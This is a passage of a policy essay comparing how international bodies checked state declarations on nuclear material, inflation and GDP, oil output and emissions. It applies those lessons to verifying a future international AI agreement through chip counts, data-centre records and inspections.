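North Korea faced weak consequences for violating its safeguards agreement. The Security Council merely invited it to comply (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). In 1994 North Korea emptied the reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history. The IAEA suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea left the agency. The United States proposed sanctions but then negotiated a deal under which North Korea froze its programme in return for two power reactors worth about $4 billion. The deal postponed inspection of the suspected waste stores for at least five years. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

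The North Korean episode helped change the rules for other countries, though Iraq had been the larger shock. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered an Iraqi weapons programme that annual visits to declared sites had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. North Korea then showed that samples could expose undeclared work, but also that a state could keep inspectors away from the sites that mattered.

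In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1997), it requires states to report on their whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. It also allows inspectors to enter any building on a nuclear site and take environmental samples beyond declared locations. The protocol applies only to states that accept it, and a state with something to hide has good reason to refuse.

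The IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. The conclusion rests on finding no evidence of undeclared activity, which is stronger support if inspectors were likely to detect such activity. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has a secret plant, and inspectors would find it half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If they would find it nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

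### Economic statistics: Argentina's censure and China's grade

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) must give it accurate data. The IMF (2012) invoked this obligation against Argentina over its GDP figures and its consumer price index for Greater Buenos Aires. Critics had long thought the official rate understated inflation. The government had fined statisticians who published figures that contradicted its own, according to Business Insider's *The IMF Has Put Argentina On The Road To The Worst Punishment* (2013).

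The IMF found Argentina in breach in July 2011, issued a formal statement of concern in September 2012 and censured it on 1 February 2013, the first time it had censured any member. According to Bretton Woods Project's *Fund censures Argentina over inflation figures* (2013), it could next have declared Argentina ineligible to use its funds, then suspended its voting rights and finally ended its membership. Bangkok Post's *Argentina to launch new inflation data method* reports that Argentina's economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, complained of a "double standard" but promised a new price index by the end of the year.

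The IMF asked Argentina to measure inflation with methods that met international guidelines, not to publish a particular rate. Outsiders can judge such methods without knowing the true rate. When the IMF censured Argentina, it set a deadline of late September 2013, but that December it set a new series of deadlines, running to February 2015, instead of moving to the next penalty. It lifted the censure in November 2016, more than five years after finding the breach.

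The censure may have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of an election. In late 2015 Argentines elected a new government, which had little reason to defend its predecessor's statistics. The IMF (2016) praised the authorities for improving the data "in such a short period", which fits a change of government better than the slow effect of a censure nearly four years old.

The IMF reserves censure for proven breaches, but it also grades the data of members it has not accused of anything. An A means the data are adequate for its reviews of the economy, a B that they have shortcomings but are broadly adequate, a C that the shortcomings somewhat hamper the reviews, and a D that they seriously hamper them. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), its latest assessment of China, gave the country a B overall and a C for its national accounts. The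 standard scoring formula produced a B for the national accounts, but IMF staff lowered it because they gave more weight to missing detail.

China does not publish quarterly GDP broken down into consumption, investment and trade. It reports real output for nine kinds of activity, against an average of 26 in the G20 group of large economies. The C is therefore a judgement about how much China publishes, not a finding that its growth figures are false. A government that invented detailed and consistent figures could score better than an honest one that published little.

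IMF staff tested China's official growth figures separately. They used data from 57 other emerging economies to estimate how GDP growth usually moves with trade, electricity use, credit and tax revenue, then predicted China's growth from its own indicators. A simple version of the model predicted growth well below the official rate. When they allowed for the sizes of different sectors, most of the gap disappeared, and official growth was clearly too high only in 2005–08 and 2015–19.

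Allowing for sectors avoids the weakness of the Keqiang index, but the staff also preferred this version because it "provides a better fit to China". That is a poor reason, since the only Chinese growth rate it could fit is the official one, which they were testing. With their second method, which combined indicators from within China, they compared departures from trend and found little difference from official growth in recent quarters. The results also suggested a somewhat slower recovery after the pandemic than officials reported.

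China told the IMF that it measures GDP mainly through production and had no immediate plans to publish more detail on spending. It did promise more detail on its balance of payments, the record of its transactions with other countries, and published some in 2026. In *China's New and "Improved?" BOP Data*, Setser (2026) criticizes the new breakdown for putting the government's foreign shareholdings at zero, although the sovereign wealth fund reported $451 billion in foreign financial assets. Classifying the fund as a financial company rather than as government might explain the zero, but Setser thinks the IMF should ask China to revise the data. Still, outsiders could spot the problem only because China had published more than a total.

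### Oil: letting outsiders estimate output

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) sets production quotas to support the oil price. A member that secretly exceeds its quota earns extra revenue while the others hold back, so it has a reason to under-report its output. When members negotiate new quotas, the incentive can reverse, because higher reported output supports a claim to a larger share.

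OPEC members send their own production figures to its secretariat, but OPEC judges compliance by averaging estimates from outside organisations, which it calls secondary sources. It does this because most members either treat their output as confidential or publish numbers that many analysts consider unreliable, according to *OPEC Oil Production Data* (2018), a study by KAPSARC, a research centre in Saudi Arabia, OPEC's largest producer.

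The secondary sources combine confidential contacts, government statistics, port records and tanker tracking. Tankers reveal only part of a country's output:

> output = exports + domestic use + increase in stocks

If a country exports 2 million barrels of oil a day, uses 1 million at home and adds 100,000 to its stocks, its output is 3.1 million barrels a day, but ship trackers can count only the exports. They can miss some of those too, because crews can switch off their tracking signals. KAPSARC singles out Iran's output as particularly opaque.

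KAPSARC also found that the organisations used similar methods, so one official's false answer could skew several estimates at once. It concluded that much of the data could not be verified but that nothing more robust existed. It considered tanker tracking too immature to replace the secondary sources, though satellite coverage has improved since 2018.

The states being checked choose the sources used to check them. In March 2022 OPEC dropped the International Energy Agency (IEA), which represents oil-consuming countries, as a source and added the consultancies Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy. According to a Reuters report carried by Hart Energy, OPEC and its allies thought the IEA favoured the United States and had exaggerated how much Russian oil sanctions would remove from the market. Argus Media, itself one of the sources, reported that trust in the IEA's numbers had been eroding for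 two years. The IEA had also been pressing the group to pump more. In response, the IEA made its monthly update on the group's output public, according to MEES, an oil-industry newsletter.

In February 2025 OPEC dropped Rystad and the US Energy Information Administration, the last government agency on its list of sources, and added three more private firms, Kpler, OilX and ESAI. Private firms have a commercial reason to be accurate, because oil traders who rely on a bad estimate lose money. But the firms also depend on contacts in producing countries, and they now know that OPEC can drop a source.

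Removing one source usually changes the average only slightly. If five sources put a member's output at 4 million barrels a day and a sixth puts it at 4.3 million, the average is 4.05 million. Dropping the sixth lowers it to 4 million. If the member's quota is 4 million, it is then in compliance instead of 50,000 barrels a day over its limit. OPEC cannot fine members, so the main consequence of overproduction is pressure from other members to pump less later.

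### Greenhouse gases: reviewing the report rather than the air

Under the Paris Agreement, countries submit a report every two years that includes an inventory of their greenhouse gas emissions and describes progress towards their own climate targets. According to WRI, an environmental research organisation, a team of experts reviews each report, and then other governments can question the country about it in a session called the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress".

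The experts can compare the report with the agreed rules, ask for explanations, point out errors and recommend improvements. They may not make political judgements, decide whether a country's target or policies are good enough, or dispute a developing country's decision that it needs the looser reporting rules available to it. UNFCCC's *General and cross-cutting aspects for the technical expert review*, the UN climate secretariat's guide for reviewers, covers these limits. The treaty calls the system "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". Even a significant and persistent inconsistency in a country's reporting goes to the treaty's compliance committee only if that country consents.

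Reviewers mostly work from documents. If a country has 1,000 gas wells and assumes that each leaks 10 tonnes of methane a year, it reports 10,000 tonnes. Reviewers can check the multiplication and ask how the country arrived at the 10-tonne figure. If the wells really leak 17 tonnes each, the report may show no sign of it. Satellites might detect the difference, but the reviewers have no satellites and no right to inspect the wells.

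Atmospheric measurements have a small role in checking declared emissions because the international guidelines for inventories describe them as an optional check. Britain and Switzerland publish comparisons of their inventories with these measurements for some gases. The measurements are optional partly for a scientific reason, since one country's carbon dioxide is hard to isolate. That difficulty matters less for CFC-11 and large methane leaks, which scientists have located from outside the countries responsible. The other reason is probably political. Governments that refused outside judgement of their targets were unlikely to accept outside measurement of their emissions, especially when only some countries own the instruments.

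The review system has at least become routine. Experts completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*, and the second round of reports is due in December 2026. Governments are to review the rules by 2028, according to C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026). That review gives them a chance to add measurements.

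### Physical traces, access and penalties

| Case | Physical trace | Access | Consequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium | Samples of plutonium and waste | Allowed at declared sites, refused at two others | Small loss of aid, sanctions proposed but not imposed | Proof of a false declaration, but no reliable total |
| Argentina's prices and GDP | None | Officials and their methods | Censure, with loss of votes and membership possible | Acceptable methods after five years |
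| OPEC members' output | Tankers, for exports | Mostly informal contacts | Pressure from other members | Monthly estimates of uncertain accuracy |
| Emissions under the Paris Agreement | Gases in the air, rarely used | Documents and answers to questions | Recommendations | Better-documented reports, with little test of their truth |

A physical trace gave the clearest proof of a false declaration, but inspectors could date North Korea's plutonium only because the state let them wipe its glove boxes. With satellite images alone, they would have had two suspicious sites and no proof of undeclared plutonium. A government that knows how North Korea was caught may clean more thoroughly or refuse entry earlier. The right to request access is still useful when a state refuses, provided that refusal is itself a breach, as it was for North Korea. A country that declines to explain a suspicious emissions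 figure faces no comparable finding of breach.

Argentina's case shows that an international body can challenge a figure without physical evidence by examining the method behind it. This works less well against a government that describes a sound method and then enters false data. The case is also weak evidence on whether penalties work, since the election could also explain the correction. North Korea faced the threat of much heavier penalties and froze its programme without ever correcting its declaration. But a nuclear weapon is worth far more to a government than a flattering inflation rate, so the difference in outcomes may have little to do with the penalties.

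Who has to admit the error may matter more. Argentina's new government could blame the old one, and Liaoning's governor exposed false figures from before he took office. When scientists traced CFC-11 to eastern China, Beijing could act against private factories without admitting that it had lied. North Korea's leaders would have had to admit their own deception. These four cases fit the pattern, but they were not chosen at random, and each has other explanations.

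The cases are too few to separate the effects of traces, access and penalties, and most are failures that somebody discovered. Iraq passed routine inspections for years, and only a war exposed its programme. Any state still deceiving inspectors would be missing from the table.

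## What this means for verifying an international AI agreement

Most governments must let inspectors check their nuclear material and must answer the IMF's questions about their inflation statistics, but no treaty requires them to let anyone check their AI figures.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained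 how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

None of the arrangements described here lets one state check what another declares about its AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments on 23 November to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk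 management framework within a year* (2026). The accord that American AI executives signed with Trump in September relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). China is setting up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China Daily says has 38 founding members and aims to spread AI's benefits and help poorer countries develop it.

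### Why past errors are a poor guide

Officials have mostly gained from making AI figures look large, but under a limit on computing power, a government would gain from making them look small, because it could keep using any computing power it didn't declare.

If a country understates its compute to appear within a treaty cap, correcting for its past exaggeration makes the estimate worse. Suppose a treaty caps each country at 2 million H100e, and a country with 2.5 million declares 1.9 million. Its earlier published figures were typically 20 per cent too high, so an analyst who applies the old correction divides 1.9 million by 1.2 and gets about 1.6 million. That estimate is about 0.9 million too low, compared with 0.6 million for the declaration itself.

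Past cases suggest that governments do misreport in the direction that benefits them. Autocracies reported more growth than their night-time lights implied, but not while a higher income would have made them ineligible for cheap World Bank loans. China's provinces, which had inflated growth figures to support, reported far more coal use for 2010 than the central government, which had an energy-saving target.

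Officials in the same country could also distort the same figure in opposite directions. Under a treaty, a mayor who wants to attract AI companies would still gain from a high figure, while the national government would gain from a low one. If mayors add 15 per cent and the national government then removes 30 per cent, the country declares about 80 per cent of what it has. An outsider who knew only about the mayors' exaggeration would lower the declared figure when it should be raised.

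Some outside estimates would shift too, because they rely on official data. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site depends on the rack occupancy reported by the surrounding zone, which now benefits from reporting a high rate but might report a low one under a cap. The ceiling set by the site's cooling equipment would not change. Outsiders checking compliance with a cap would need an upper limit like this one, rather than the lower limit they need to check a boast.

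The treaty's terms determine whether officials will tend to overstate or understate their figures. If each state had to stay below 80 per cent of its declared starting stock, it would gain by overstating the stock at first and understating it later. Participants at the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. If the pools allocated chips according to reported use, governments would have a reason to exaggerate that use, as African schools exaggerated enrolment when their grants depended on it.

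Understatement is also harder to detect than overstatement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) points out that a state can easily demonstrate an AI capability but has great difficulty proving that it lacks one. The same applies to data centres. If 5 per cent of the sites on a state's list do not exist, inspectors who visit 50 of them at random have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. But visits to listed sites will not reveal any that the state has left off the list.

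Inspectors can partly get around this because the supply of AI chips is finite:

> unexplained chips = chips supplied − chips that inspectors have accounted for

The more chips inspectors account for, the fewer could be in a secret project, but how many remain depends on an uncertain estimate of total supply. Suppose inspectors had confirmed 1.6 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, which is the official total if it is in 16-bit format. ChinaTalk's ranges for each source of chips imply that the country had between 1.2 and 3 million. The unexplained stock could then be anything from zero to 1.4 million, and better records of chip sales would narrow that range more than further visits would.

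Figures published before an agreement sets a limit could also help verify it. China's industry ministry has a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030, equivalent to about 10 million H100s at 16-bit precision. If the ministry announced that it had met the target while the government declared 5 million H100 equivalents to a treaty body, the government would have to explain the difference. The ministry could stop publishing the series, as the statistics bureau did with youth unemployment, but foreign analysts would still have the earlier figures. Those figures will be less useful if officials have already begun to adjust them because they expect a treaty.

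### What the proposals do with a state's own figures

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods into those a state can use alone, those that need access to another state's sites, and those that depend on special hardware. Most detailed proposals begin with a declaration and combine several of these methods to test it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the AI work a state has declared from the work it has not. For declared work, a verifier must establish that a model came from the data and code the state named and passes whatever tests the rules require. To rule out undeclared work, the verifier must establish that known data centres are doing only the declared work and that nobody has hidden other data centres or large collections of chips. These tasks correspond roughly to checking correctness and completeness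 under the nuclear treaty.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

In principle each layer could check compliance without the others, so a state that fooled one would still face five more. This gives less protection if the layers would fail for the same reason. In an opaque state, whistleblowers and interviewees both have reason to fear the same government, so their silence is closer to one piece of evidence than two. The three technical layers would not share that weakness, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

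#### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts verification with a state's own list of its chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no chips are removed. The survey favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make AI chips and a hidden site may be hard to detect. Inspectors could begin this work immediately if governments let them in.

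*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. A council led by the United States and China would govern the treaty, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have banned it. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s together outside a monitored facility.

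Under this draft, states would locate chips through mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, electricity data, whistleblowers, inspections at suspicious sites and their own intelligence agencies. The United States and China would each keep the right to check the other independently, including by national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors). To go undetected, an inaccurate declaration would therefore have to agree with several sources that the declaring state does not control.

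*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor how each state regulates its own AI companies. Data centres would supply usage reports, which inspectors could check against what they found on site. States without an approved system could not import advanced chips. Suppliers could enforce this because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies.

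The threat of losing imports would matter less to China than to most countries, because Chinese-made chips already provide about half of the AI computing power inside the country, by ChinaTalk's count. But under Belfield's rule, a state that imports all its chips would face a large and immediate penalty for refusing inspection, which North Korea did not face.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. The agency compares what states tell it with what its inspectors find and with open sources such as news reports and scientific papers. Krawec rates an AI version of the agency's database of open sources as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without any government's consent. Krawec gives a low feasibility rating to a confidential inventory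 of the hardware in each data centre, the closest equivalent to a nuclear declaration, because no international body has the power to require it.

#### Showing what the chips compute

Verifiers cannot tell from a chip count whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs its work and verifiers check the log, for example by rerunning some of the declared jobs. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

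The log would have to be very accurate to enforce a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations. An H100 working at half its peak 16-bit speed performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run at the limit takes about 560,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its log left 8 per cent of them unexplained, the operator could have trained a model at the limit. No national estimate of computing capacity is nearly that precise.

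A more reliable log would record the work as it happens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes equipment that captures all the data entering or leaving a data centre. For each piece of data, it stores the time and a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the data. Any change to the data would almost certainly change the hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash. If the verifier later asks about a particular week, the operator must show that the declared work matches the stored hashes.

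The operator would still have to reveal the data to someone for this comparison. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the states would build and guard together. The operator would load the real data there, and software would check it against the hashes and test whether the work had followed the rules. Only the result would leave the building. The states would also inspect each other's recording equipment. These inspections matter because Chinese power plants that maintained their own chimney monitors reported large cuts in sulphur dioxide that a satellite did not detect.

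Such a record would make it much harder to invent a history after an inspector asks for one. But it would cover only the building that contains the equipment, so verifiers would still need to find the chips.

Limiting the hardware could reduce the need for logs. Training a large model requires groups of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users in text requires very little. Scher and Thiergart discuss restricting the data flow in and out of each group, so that the chips could serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would then check the connections instead of the computations. A state that wanted to train permitted models would need other facilities.

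#### What is ready now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding form of auditing is not yet feasible. That form includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of development, though closer physical access could often make up for missing technology.

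Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the medium term. They judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They reached this conclusion even while assuming that developers could spread training across many small sites and that AI would become much more efficient, both of which would make verification harder. The conclusion does depend on governments paying for the work and letting others install equipment in their data centres.

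### Which rules could rest on declarations

A treaty could at least remove much of the confusion over definitions that makes published AI figures hard to interpret. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a limit on computing can refer to total operations or to operations per second, and that the agreement must specify which chips count. If the treaty also fixed the number format, a gap between a state's declared figure and an outside count would be stronger evidence of manipulation than it is today.

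| Rule | How far it could rest on declarations | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Share chips or pool computing power | Largely | A count by the recipients or the operator of the pool |
| Cap total computing power | As a starting list | Chip sales records, inspections and satellite images |
| Limit the size of training runs | Very little | Records made inside data centres |
| Test models before wide release | Very little | Proof that the tested model is the released one |
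| Report serious incidents | Mostly | Whistleblowers and reports from foreign victims |
| Keep humans in charge of military decisions | Almost entirely | A method that armed forces would accept |

Capacity claims are the easiest to check from outside, but evidence that might show a state had declared only half its chips would not reveal 1,000 undeclared H100s. Those could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. A cap on total capacity could therefore work despite estimation errors that would make a low training limit unenforceable without inspections.

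National adoption rates would matter little to an agreement on dangerous AI, since the danger is the same whether 30 or 80 per cent of factories use machine vision. The important question about use is what large data centres do, which leaves almost no trace outside the building, so on-site records are the main way to check. Declared training runs could still show a suspicious pattern, such as a cluster just below the size that requires approval. Honest developers might also keep their runs below that size to avoid the paperwork, so a cluster would justify examining the runs but would not be evidence that anyone had lied about them.

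Claims about effects include safety test results, which raise problems that chip counts do not. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a civil-society project's summary of a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, includes checks on whether developers have done safety testing properly. A verifier would have to know that the state released the same model it tested, which secure hardware could in principle establish. Even an authentic result might mean little. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing AI models as still in its early stages, and Baker and colleagues note that a model can satisfy a technical rule without being safe in the way the rule's drafters intended.

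Incidents are even harder to verify, because the laboratory where one happened may hold the only evidence. Suppose one country reports 40 serious incidents in a year and another reports two. The second country may have safer systems, fewer systems or officials who report less, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts alone. Covid-19 tolls could be checked against death records kept by a separate office. An AI system's attack on a company abroad can be checked in a similar way, because the victim can report it too, but a near miss inside a military laboratory leaves no such second record.

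A treaty could encourage honest reporting by imposing no penalty for incidents that a state reports promptly and a serious penalty for those that come to light later. This would help most with accidents at private companies, which a government can report without blaming itself. Governments would probably be slower to report their own accidents.

The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described would currently rest on trust. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited now and still limited after five years of effort. States sometimes accept rules they cannot verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, which Harack and colleagues attribute partly to the great powers' belief that secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. By contrast, states waited decades to conclude a chemical weapons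 treaty, until they had solved the problem of verification. Governments are therefore likely to accept declarations alone where a lie would gain the other side little, as with sharing research on AI risks, but not where a secret training run might change the balance of power.

### Objections to inspection and monitoring

Inspections can expose secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. An inspector who counts chips at a military data centre also learns where it is, which would help an enemy attack it. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his security services worked. A state that refuses inspection may therefore be hiding something other than a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, so that the verifier would not have to prove the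 reason for it.

The hashes and the neutral data centre are meant to reduce this conflict. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Nobody has yet shown this at scale against a hostile government, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own draft treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, so its findings on technical feasibility do not show that governments would agree to the checks. A government may reasonably accept some uncertainty about its rival rather than allow that rival's equipment into its own data centres.

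Remote images cannot show what a data centre computes, and serious proposals do not rely on them for that purpose. Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to their six layers, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends them as part of a wider toolkit. If a state's declaration omitted a new building with a large substation and rows of cooling units, the omission would justify a request for access but would not prove a violation, because the building might hold ordinary servers. The suspected waste stores in North Korea had the same status until the government refused to let inspectors take samples.

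Open states under-report as well. American counties had cleaner air on days when their monitors were running, and American cloud providers would not tell ChinaTalk how much computing power they rented to Chinese customers. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI companies had fallen short of promises to invest in safety and had suppressed whistleblowers. An agreement that assumed honesty from open states and deceit from opaque ones would be unfair and would miss violations.

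Even under equal rules, open states would be scrutinized more closely than opaque ones. As with nuclear inspections, a year without any revelation is reassuring only if a violation would probably have come to light, and employees and journalists are much less likely to expose one in an opaque state. Open states would therefore have good reason to reject an agreement that relied mainly on whistleblowers and the press. Recording equipment that both sides have inspected would reduce the imbalance, because it does not depend on anyone in the monitored country being free to speak.
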